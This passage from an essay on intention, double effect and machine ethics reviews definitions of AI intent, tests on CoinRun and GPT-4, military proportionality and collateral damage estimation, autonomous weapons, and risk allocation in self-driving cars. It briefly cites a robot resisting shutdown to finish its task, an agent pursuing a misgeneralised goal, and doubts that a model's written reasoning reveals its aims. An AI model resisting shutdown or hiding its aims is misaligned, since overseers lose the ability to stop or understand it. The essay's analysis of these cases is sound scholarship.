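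On a single raid, this measure can't distinguish the two bombers. When the children will die only if the pilot bombs the plant, bombing it makes their deaths as likely as possible, so even the tactical bomber gets a quotient of 1. Testing the agent in altered scenarios, which the researchers also recommend, could help. If the children moved to another building, the terror bomber would follow them and the tactical bomber would not, so only the tactical bomber's quotient would fall. This is Bratman's test in numerical form, and it works only if the investigator thinks to include a scenario in which the children have moved.

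### Tests on trained systems

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) corrects a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Under part of that definition, agents intend only the best result they think their act could have. Ward and colleagues imagine a program that recommends videos and is rewarded when the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program its highest reward. Under the older definition, the program intends only that the user "watch" while asleep, even though it can't make anyone fall asleep.

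Ward and colleagues drop the requirement that the result be the best possible, and they guarantee an outcome only in circumstances where it contributes to the agent's reason for acting. They prove that, under the new definition, agents never intentionally cause outcomes they believe they cannot influence. Agents intend their means, as in the doctrine of double effect. For example, a robot that resists being switched off to finish fetching coffee intends to stay on.

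This definition still refers to the agent's beliefs, which are hard to find inside a trained system. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, which tests whether the system's behaviour changes when an outcome is guaranteed in its environment. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always chooses the best action, however its environment changes, and gives up its default behaviour only for a strict improvement. No real system is likely to meet these conditions fully.

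They first apply the behavioural test to other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it directly in front of the trained program, the program ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin did not change the program's behaviour, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running there. A second program, trained with coins in many places, did change course to collect the coin, so it passed the test for intending to get it.

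The first program was rewarded during training for collecting coins, so its behaviour counts against the suggestion that a program wants whatever it was rewarded for.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, by adding a sentence to a conversation and comparing the replies.

| What GPT-4 was doing | What the new sentence guaranteed | What GPT-4 did next | Result of the test |
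|---|---|---|---|
| Telling someone with a possible heart attack to call for help and not treat themselves | An ambulance is on the way | Recommended aspirin | It intended the person to seek help |
| Following an instruction to make the user say "banana" | The user has said "banana" | Stopped hinting | It intended the user to say "banana" |
| Following the same instruction | The user has said "apple" | Kept hinting | It did not intend the user to say "apple" |
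| Translating French instructions for making an explosive | The user already knows how to make it | Refused to translate | It intended the user to learn how to make it |

The last result is hard to believe because the new sentence guaranteeing that the user had the knowledge also named the explosive in plain English. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with an explosive until then. Alternatively, it may have made the connection from the start, and the explicit mention led it to give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. If so, they think teaching the user may have been intentional after all.

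This problem extends beyond explosives, because nobody can guarantee an outcome in a conversation without also telling the model something. The experiments are also single conversations with an old model, so they demonstrate the method but don't measure its reliability. None of them compares a harm used as a means with the same harm as a side effect, which is the comparison that matters for the doctrine.

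Researchers still use the definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts it but applies it to a system's design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason the algorithm has its structure. Intention in this sense may be easier to investigate, since designers can explain their choices. But this version would miss aims that nobody designed, such as the first CoinRun program's habit of running to the end of the level.

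### A model's written reasoning

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a more direct way to learn what they intend. In another test, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey," and asked it to write down its internal reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first. Once the user had said it, GPT-4 moved on to "banana."

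GPT-4's reasoning agreed with its behaviour, but the model only had to repeat the plan in its instructions. The test therefore can't show whether written reasoning would reveal an aim that nobody had mentioned. Madur found that the moral theory a model names can change while its verdict stays the same, which is one reason to doubt that it would.

What models write about a harm may also differ from what they do when avoiding it means giving something up. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether language models acting as agents will give something up to avoid killing animals. Every model it tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. In a 2025 study by Jotautaitė and colleagues, models showed roughly the opposite tendency in writing, justifying harm to farmed animals but declining to justify it for other animals. The two studies set different tasks, so the contrast does not prove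 that any one model was inconsistent, but it is a reason not to infer models' choices from their written opinions.

An AI system's written reasoning is more useful as a hypothesis to test than as proof of what the system intends. Suppose a system that plans air raids writes that its only target is a munitions plant. Investigators could tell it, in a simulation, that the people living next to the plant will die whatever it does, but that the plant will survive unless it attacks. If it then calls off the raid, its written reasoning probably left something out.

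### Intent in criminal law

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) takes its definitions from English and American criminal law, partly so that programmers and courts will mean the same thing by "intent." Investigators can at least examine the inside of an algorithm, whereas judges have told juries, as Ashton notes, that they cannot take the top off a man's head and look at his intent.

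The law already has a means condition. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court held that he intended to corrupt a public official. The law also recognises "oblique" intent, which covers side effects that the defendant knows are virtually certain. The standard example resembles Duff's case of the man who blows up a plane for the insurance money.

Ashton shows in a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), that the passengers' deaths are unintended on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, because the bomber would still want the insurance money if the passengers were going to die anyway. To cover such cases, he adds a probability threshold. Agents obliquely intend a side effect if its probability is above the threshold, given either the act or the success of their plan. The second alternative matters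 if the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, since the passengers will probably live but are almost certain to die if the plan works.

A machine built to avoid oblique intent could not follow the doctrine of double effect. The tactical bomber is certain that people will die if his raid succeeds, so he obliquely intends their deaths, however important the target. Ashton mentions a proposed exception for people whose purpose is to avoid the result they cause, such as a father who throws his child from a burning building. The exception would not cover the tactical bomber, who isn't trying to save the people his raid will kill.

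Ashton's definition of direct intent is even broader. An agent can meet its "aim" requirement by having an alternative that was less likely to cause the result. The tactical bomber could have stayed home, so if he foresees the deaths, he seems to intend them directly under this definition. The same reasoning would make almost every avoidable side effect directly intended. Ashton is right that courts often have to infer aims from choices, but having a safer alternative is only weak evidence of an aim.

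His account of "ulterior" intent is more useful for software. Someone has ulterior intent when they are committed now to acting with intent later if certain circumstances arise. A program that stops learning once released may be committed in this way, so investigators could look for intended harms before any occur.

### The choice of variables and alternatives

Counterfactual definitions, like the logic-based programs, face the closeness problem, because the verdict can depend on how finely someone describes the facts. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model. On Thomson's looped track, they find that whoever turns the trolley intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for the collision and his death, but intends to kill him if it has a single variable for his death.

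Whether a harm counts as intended also depends on the causal arrows between variables. The terror bomber intends the civilians' deaths if those deaths cause the enemy to believe the civilians are dead, and this belief causes the surrender. In Lewis's version of the case, the explosions cause the deaths and the belief separately. Guaranteeing the deaths would then not produce the surrender, so the deaths are a side effect.

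One could answer that the right model is the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using a single variable for the hit and the death if the agent cannot even imagine the man being hit without dying. The closeness problem then becomes a factual question about how an agent represents the world. This may be unwelcome, because machines with more detailed models of the world would be excused more often. A system that represents the hit and the death separately would intend less harm than a cruder system that does exactly the same thing.

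Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that there is a fact about what a system's goal is. They ask whether a mouse running through a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Since we can always describe a goal more finely, they conclude that measures of goal-directedness only show how well a formal model fits a system. That conclusion seems too strong, because experiments can settle some of these questions. For example, we could swap the cheese for other food, much as Ward and colleagues swapped "banana" for "apple." But experiments can't solve the closeness problem. If a system would also turn the trolley onto a man who was going to survive the collision, that only confirms the undisputed point that it doesn't need his death.

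McMahan's repair is more promising, because it covers people who intend an effect on someone and believe that effect is enough to cause serious harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an AI system expects from a decision in terms of the system's own internal causal model. Researchers could combine the two ideas by identifying the effects a system intends to have on people and checking whether its model predicts serious harm from them. This test would count hitting the man on the loop against the system, however the system represents his death. The deaths near the munitions plant would be excluded, because the tactical bomber intends no effect on those people. But the test would require a reliable way to read the system's internal model.

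The verdict also depends on which alternatives we compare with the act. Suppose the commander choosing between a day raid and a night raid on the factory counts each death twice as heavily as each life saved. The day raid saves 600 people and kills 100, so it scores 600 − 200 = 400. The night raid saves 500 and kills 20, so it scores 500 − 40 = 460, and he chooses it. If exactly 20 people were going to die whatever he did, the day raid would score 600 − 40 = 560 and he would switch to it. So on both Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and Ward and colleagues', he intends the 20 deaths, even though he chose the night raid to keep the number of deaths down. Both definitions could also class a machine that obeyed the minimisation condition as intending harm, for the same reason.

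Under both definitions, the modeller chooses the alternatives and can avoid this result by comparing the night raid only with no raid. But that comparison can miss real intentions. Suppose a pilot values destroying a plant at 100 and the deaths of some people he hates at 5, and subtracts 10 for flying. He takes a route that kills them, scoring 95, although another route would destroy the plant without killing anyone and score 90. If the plant were going to be destroyed anyway, he would stay home and score 100. The set containing only the plant's destruction therefore meets both conditions, and the deaths count as unintended. Comparing his route with the harmless one shows that he chose the lethal route for the deaths.

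### Side effects for an agent that maximises one number

Both bombers in the first example simply maximise utility, yet one intends the deaths and the other causes them as a side effect. So an agent that maximises a single number can have side effects in the causal sense. But the distinction does not affect what it does, because each raid scores 89 and an agent with these values would be equally willing to fly either. To follow the doctrine, it would need a separate rule against using harm as a means, or a utility function that gives extra weight to such harm.

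A more worrying case is an agent whose utility function leaves out the harm. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intends an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. Suppose a delivery robot's utility depends only on how quickly parcels arrive. If hitting a pedestrian does not change the delivery time, the robot can never intend to hit one, so its indifference to pedestrians lets it pass the means condition.

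The doctrine would not excuse the robot, because a side effect still needs a proportionate reason. But a person who accepts a side effect has at least had the chance to weigh it. If the robot's model has no variable for injuries, the robot has not accepted the injury in this sense, and the people who designed or deployed the robot are responsible for the failure to weigh it.

*HarvestBench* deals with a case closer to the doctrine's, because the model can see both the animal and what it must give up to spare the animal. How much a model will give up is evidence of how heavily it weighs the harm. To test whether it also treats harm differently when the harm is a means, researchers could compare two situations in which sparing the animal requires the same sacrifice, one where the animal is merely in the way and one where killing it helps complete the task. A model that weighed only outcomes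 would give up the same amount in both.

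## Weapons and vehicles that must weigh side effects

Armies and carmakers are giving machines some decisions that foreseeably hurt people. A weapon that selects its own targets needs a limit on how many bystanders it may endanger, and a self-driving car needs a way to distribute the danger it creates. Lawyers and engineers have had to work on both problems while philosophers still disagree about proportionality.

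### The legal rule for attacks

International law has its own proportionality rule, in article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. An attack is unlawful if it may be expected to cause incidental harm to civilians and their property that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (quoted in EJIL: Talk!, *Chatham House Report on Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*). The rule is also part of customary law, so it binds states that have not joined the treaty, such as the United States. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, calls the rule's essence uncontroversial.

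Another paragraph of the same article forbids attacks on civilians as such, which rules out the terror bomber's raid however much it would achieve. For incidental harm, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the attacker must have taken all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise the harm, and must not have expected it to be excessive. Together, these rules largely match the doctrine's means, minimisation and proportionality conditions.

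The proportionality rule leaves out the attacker's motive. If two pilots bomb the same depot, expecting the same civilian deaths, and one is glad about the deaths, the rule gives the same result for both raids, as Scanlon thinks morality should. Motive can still matter elsewhere in the treaty, which prohibits violence whose primary purpose is to terrorise civilians. McMahan's pilot, who bombs a military facility only because the explosion will destroy the children's hospital next door, might satisfy the proportionality rule and still break the ban on attacking civilians.

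Whether an attack breaks the rule also depends on what the attacker could expect, not on what actually happens. A commander who has checked carefully and has good reason to think a warehouse is empty does not break it if forty people turn out to be sheltering there. A commander who attacks expecting forty deaths for a trivial gain breaks it even if everyone escapes. The doctrine likewise concerns foreseen harm, but writers on it usually discuss cases where the agent did foresee the harm, whereas the words "may be expected" also cover a commander who could have found out about the people in the warehouse and didn't bother.

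Only a concrete and direct military advantage can justify the harm. Higher wages at home do not count, which fits Hurka's view that only some benefits are relevant. The justice of the war does not count either, so an invading commander can cite the advantage of capturing a bridge just as a defending commander can. McMahan and many other philosophers, however, doubt that advancing an unjust aim can justify killing civilians.

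Judging whether civilian deaths are "excessive" is much harder, because commanders can estimate the deaths but have no unit for military advantage. They could try to convert the advantage into lives, for example by estimating how many of their own soldiers would die if they left an enemy gun in place. This might work for a single gun, but the estimate for a headquarters would depend on how the enemy would respond, how long the war would last and what else the army was planning. Even a good estimate would not settle how many civilian deaths are too many for each soldier saved, because the treaty gives no ratio.

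Wright, in an article for military lawyers on this question, proposes a partly subjective, partly objective standard. A mixed standard makes sense because the commander must judge with limited information, but "I thought it was worth it" can't be a complete defence. Wright's standard also doesn't provide a ratio. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court avoids borderline cases by requiring more for a conviction. The harm must have been *clearly* excessive, and the attacker must have known that it would be.

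### How far experts agree

The lack of a formula might not matter much if experienced people gave similar answers. *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do. Participants read about attacks on two legitimate targets, the enemy's main headquarters and a fairly small airbase. For each attack, they could permit no civilian casualties, permit almost any number, name a maximum, or decline to give a reasoned answer.

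According to a summary in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy*, the experts were more likely than a comparison group of 960 Americans to name a maximum, but their numbers for the headquarters varied enormously.

| | Academic experts in law and ethics | US and Israeli officers |
|---|---:|---:|
| People surveyed | 289 | 234 |
| Median number of casualties permitted | 125 | 50 |
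| Gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles | 450 | 183 |
| Gap divided by the median | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Relative to each group's median, the officers disagreed about as much as the academics. The officers' answers were closer together in absolute terms, but their median was also lower. Even the academics at the 40th and 60th percentiles were 100 casualties apart.

The experts did better on other measures. Both expert groups permitted more casualties for the headquarters than for the airbase, while the general public hardly distinguished between the two. Details that should not matter, such as the order of the targets and whether participants had seen a number beforehand, influenced the academics as much as the general public but had no significant effect on the officers.

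Some of the disagreement may have been about facts. One officer might imagine a headquarters whose loss would end the war, and another one that the enemy could replace in a week. They could then name very different numbers while using the same exchange rate between advantage and lives. But officers in real wars also face this problem, because they have to estimate an advantage that nobody can observe. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, in an article published by CFHU, describes the missing exchange rate as a coefficient that would turn military value into permitted casualties. The researchers had hoped the experts could supply this coefficient, but the experts could not.

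Political views also affect these judgments. In an earlier experiment that the Israel Democracy Institute summarises, 331 lawyers and legal academics assessed a plan for a targeted killing. They were more likely to call the plan proportionate when its goal was more important and when it infringed rights less severely. But the probability of calling it proportionate was 90.9% for "hawks", 78.1% for "centrists" and 52.1% for "doves". Both factors affected all three groups in similar ways.

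PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026) reports on six newer studies with thousands of participants in Israel and the United States. The researchers asked participants how many unintended civilian deaths would be morally acceptable in a strike on a headquarters and, separately, how many deaths they thought were unavoidable. Asking both questions makes it easier to distinguish moral disagreement from disagreement about what the strike would require.

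One response is to rely less on the number. Amichai Cohen, a law professor quoted by CFHU, suggests focusing on how an army reaches its decision and whether it investigates civilian harm afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, proposes understanding the rule through virtue ethics, which judges actions by what a person of good character would do. Both suggestions could improve how commanders decide, but they are difficult to turn into software because a program that completes every step of a careful procedure can still need a limit at the end.

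### Estimating the damage

Armies have already turned part of the judgment into arithmetic. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that a newer edition has since replaced, includes five basic questions:

1. Have we identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the damage to them and still accomplish the mission?
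4. How many civilian casualties do we expect?
5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does a more senior commander need to decide?

Analysts use tables and worksheets to answer the fourth question. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Collateral Damage Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) lists a casualty estimation worksheet and reference tables of "collateral effects radii," the distances within which weapons may cause unintended damage. In a simplified version of the method, an analyst finds the buildings inside the radius and multiplies their floor area by the number of people likely to be in each square metre. Suppose the radius contains 4,000 square metres of offices, with one person per 100 square metres by day and a quarter as many at night. The analyst would estimate that the attack exposes 40 people by day and 10 at night, then estimate how many of them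 it would probably hurt.

The third question is the minimisation condition, and the same tables help answer it because analysts can use them to compare options such as a smaller bomb or a later hour. The fifth question is the proportionality condition, which the tables do not settle. In guidance on cyber operations, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call estimation "separate and distinct from proportionality analysis."

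A commander therefore still has to decide how valuable the target is and whether the expected harm is excessive. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* explains that commanders assess how an attack would support their operations, decide how much weight to give that advantage, and compare it with the expected damage. It quotes the Pentagon's law of war manual, which requires commanders to decide in good faith based on the information they have.

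For some years the US military also used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value." According to Defense Daily, if a strike was likely to kill more people than this number, the strike commander had to ask a higher authority, in some cases the president. The practice became common in the war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed it from its doctrine in 2018.

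A cut-off like this determines who can approve a strike, not whether the strike is proportionate. If the cut-off is ten, a commander could approve an attack expected to kill nine people to destroy one truck, although nine deaths would be excessive. An attack expected to kill eleven might be proportionate if it stopped a missile launch. Tired people under pressure may treat any number below the cut-off as permission.

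Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, thinks AI will make this worse. She examines decision-support systems, which analyse satellite images, drone footage and intercepted messages and recommend targets or ways to attack them. She argues that a commander who receives many recommendations very quickly may approve them without exercising much judgment. This is her reply to the common view that these systems are less worrying than autonomous weapons because a human makes the final decision. She accepts that the same tools can help to protect civilians. Her argument applies most strongly to the fifth question, because software that supplies precise answers to the other four can make the remaining judgment look like a formality.

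### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2007 the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed that a robot could do the weighing itself. His "ethical governor" was a program that would sit between an armed robot's control system and its weapons, and block any shot that broke the rules. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The control system proposes to fire at a target.
2. The governor checks the proposal against stored prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's own rules. A single violation blocks the shot.
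3. It checks that the robot's orders actually require it to attack this target. If they do not, it holds fire.
4. It searches through the available weapons, aiming points and firing positions for an option that would stop the target with the least harm to civilians. If every effective option would exceed the harm allowed for a target of that importance, it holds fire.

Arkin designed the last step's search partly to meet Walzer's demand that soldiers make a positive effort to protect civilians. In one of his simulated tests, a drone found enemy fighters gathered at a cemetery, and the governor blocked the drone from firing because cemeteries were on its list of protected places.

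The cemetery test was easier because the program only had to look up a location. The fourth step needs a limit on civilian harm for each level of military importance, which people have to set in advance. Arkin's design shows where a program would use the coefficient that Sulitzeanu-Kenan was looking for, but does not provide a way to find it.

### Whether to delegate the judgment

Arkin's main argument for armed robots was that soldiers behave badly when they are frightened, angry or exhausted. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait before firing. Frank Richards and his companion nearly bombed a family in a cellar because German soldiers might have come out firing. An army could send a robot down the steps to look, and lose only the robot if there were soldiers inside. This is a good argument for using robots to reduce uncertainty, but a person could still decide whether to fire.

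Another argument for software is that it would apply the same limit every time, whereas the officers in the experiment differed so widely that a civilian's safety could depend on who was on duty. But consistency only helps if the limit is reasonable. A permissive setting in a widely used program would affect every strike the program is used for, not just those approved by one unusually permissive officer.

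The strongest practical objection concerns military advantage, which can change from hour to hour. A bridge may be vital in the morning and useless by the afternoon because the enemy has already crossed. A commander following the campaign knows this, but a weapon may be relying on the value somebody assigned to the bridge before launch. The objection is weaker for weapons with a narrow task. A ship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles on the open sea will rarely endanger civilians, and the advantage of stopping a missile doesn't depend on the rest of the campaign.

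A commander might reply that launching an autonomous weapon is the decision, so a human has already done the weighing. That argument is reasonable if the weapon will search an empty valley for ten minutes. If it will patrol a busy road for a day, the commander cannot know who will be beside each target when it attacks. Either the commander has approved an unknown amount of harm, or the weapon has to assess the harm of each attack. The law could reduce this problem by limiting where and for how long such weapons operate.

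Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended limits of this kind, along with bans on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and on those designed to attack people. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law and policy blog on 3 December, argues that a ban on anti-personnel systems is urgent. The objection that no machine should decide who lives or dies does not depend on how accurate the machines are.

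A ban on anti-personnel systems would still leave a proportionality problem, because an autonomous weapon that attacks only tanks can kill people near them. At the UN Security Council on 24 November, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, made the broader demand that warfare remain within the limits of human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *No weapon, technology or method of war*).

In November 2026, after 13 years of discussions about autonomous weapons, the 128 states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. They agreed to start developing international rules but did not commit to negotiating a treaty.

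Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate. The decision still gives governments a chance to say which parts of the proportionality judgment a human must make, a question the 1977 rule did not have to address.

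### Are crash injuries side effects?

Self-driving cars seem a simpler case because nobody builds them to hurt people. If a car swerves to avoid five pedestrians and hits a cyclist, the injury is a side effect by Duff's test of failure, since the swerve would have worked as well if the cyclist had not been there. The same is true of injuries caused when a car brakes too late or passes too close. In nearly every crash, then, the means condition is met, and the question is how much risk the car may impose and on whom.

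One exception would be a car with failed brakes that slows itself by scraping along an occupied car in the next lane. It needs the other car to absorb the impact, much as the trolley on Thomson's looped track needs the man's body. On Duff's test, the collision is intended but the passengers' injuries are not, because the manoeuvre would still succeed if no one were hurt. Quinn would count the manoeuvre as harmful direct agency because it deliberately involves the passengers.

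Such cases are rare, and many hard choices involve only side effects. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet would probably cause less injury. Neither rider's injury would be a means to anything, so the means condition does not help choose between them. Yet it seems unfair to hit someone because they wore a helmet.

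In 2017, a German government commission addressed choices like this in 20 rules for automated driving. It put human life ahead of property and animals. In unavoidable accidents, it prohibited both distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition and offsetting victims against one another. But it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

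The last two points need not conflict, because they can apply at different times. When engineers choose a braking system, they do not know whom it will save, and a system that prevents more injuries lowers the risk for nearly everyone. When a car is about to crash, the choice is between particular people. The commission added that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved in them. This seems to forbid a car from mounting the pavement and killing one pedestrian to save five people in the road. The doctrine would probably permit that, as it permits throwing the switch in the ordinary trolley case. The commission's rule therefore protects bystanders more strongly than the doctrine does, without mentioning intention.

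The engineers' position also differs from a driver's. A setting might shorten journeys but add a one-in-100-million chance of killing someone on each trip. A passenger would barely notice the added risk, but over a billion trips the setting will kill about ten people. Anscombe noted that people cannot build roads without predictable deaths, and the same is true of choosing this setting. The company has to decide once, in advance, whether shorter journeys are a proportionate reason for accepting those deaths.

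### Sharing out the risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a program that makes this decision explicit. At each moment, the program generates many possible paths for the car and calculates the risk each path poses to every road user. It does this by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1.

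The harm depends on speed, mass, the angle and place of impact, and whether a vehicle protects the person. If a 1.5-tonne car hits a 15-tonne truck, for example, the formula gives the car ten elevenths of the combined change in speed, so its passengers suffer more. The program does not use age, sex or other personal characteristics.

The program rejects paths above a maximum acceptable risk unless it has no alternative, so it might stay behind a cyclist instead of overtaking dangerously. It then chooses the remaining path that scores best on a combination of risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. The risk part of the score includes the average risk, the differences in risk between people, and the worst possible injury, even if it is unlikely.

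Suppose a car can pass between a truck and a cyclist along two paths, with risks in arbitrary units.

| Path | Car | Truck | Cyclist | Average risk | Average difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Close to the cyclist | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Closer to the truck | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

A program that minimised only total risk would pass close to the cyclist. One that gave equal weight to average risk and inequality would, if nothing else differed, move towards the truck, because that lowers the combined score from 7 to about 4.7. The second program still weighs consequences, but it does not simply add them up.

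However, the inequality term can lead to a bad choice. Suppose a car can take either of two paths past a pedestrian. Both expose the pedestrian to a risk of 7, but one exposes the car's passenger to a risk of 1 and the other to a risk of 7. With equal weights, the safer path gets a penalty of 4 for the average risk and 6 for the difference, 10 in total. The more dangerous path gets 7 for the average and 0 for the difference. If everything else is the same, the program will take the more dangerous path, endangering its passenger without helping anyone. The minimisation condition would forbid this.

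It is also an exception to the claim that crash harms are side effects. If the passenger faced a risk of 7 anyway, the program would not choose the dangerous path. On the counterfactual definitions of machine intention, the program therefore intends the extra risk as a means to equality. Engineers can prevent this by giving inequality less than half the weight of average risk.

Another term in the program reduces the weight of a person's risk if that person is partly responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. Geisslinger and colleagues never reduce the weight to zero. Motorists also get a small reduction because their vehicles bring more danger to the road. The term exists partly for fairness and partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. The second purpose makes the means condition relevant again, because it uses some people's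 lower protection to influence how others behave. Someone could reply that deterrence requires only the warning, not the injuries, but Bennett's terror bomber could make a similar reply.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared the program with a "selfish" planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They ran all three through 2,000 simulated scenarios and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. Their program kept the car's own risk similar to the selfish planner's and substantially reduced the risks for others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. But in the simulated crashes, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under their program and the selfish planner. The researchers attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They left the responsibility term out of the test because other road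 users did not react to the car.

The 2025 study *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* uses average risk, inequality and the worst possible harm to train a driving program. The inequality term discourages the program from lowering total risk by putting much more risk on particular people.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the 2022 planner estimates every risk from the car's own point of view. A car may detect a lorry clearly while the lorry driver is unaware of the car in a blind spot. They also criticise the planner for ignoring that one crash can hurt the people involved unequally. This second criticism seems mistaken, since the planner's harm formula accounts for mass and protection.

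Tolksdorf and colleagues tested three settings in 683 scenarios. The egoistic setting minimised the risk to the car, the altruistic setting minimised the risk to other road users, and the collective setting gave both equal weight. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's risk by about 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced other road users' average risk by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting had the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the car.

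These percentages come from simulations in which other road users did not react, and the researchers chose how uncertain those road users were about the car's movements. The collective setting also has no inequality term, so it could allow a high risk to one cyclist if this lowered the total risk. The risks are still side effects, and a passenger who wants to reach work sooner gains from some of them. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to public agreement, and ask how much risk society is willing to accept in exchange for mobility.
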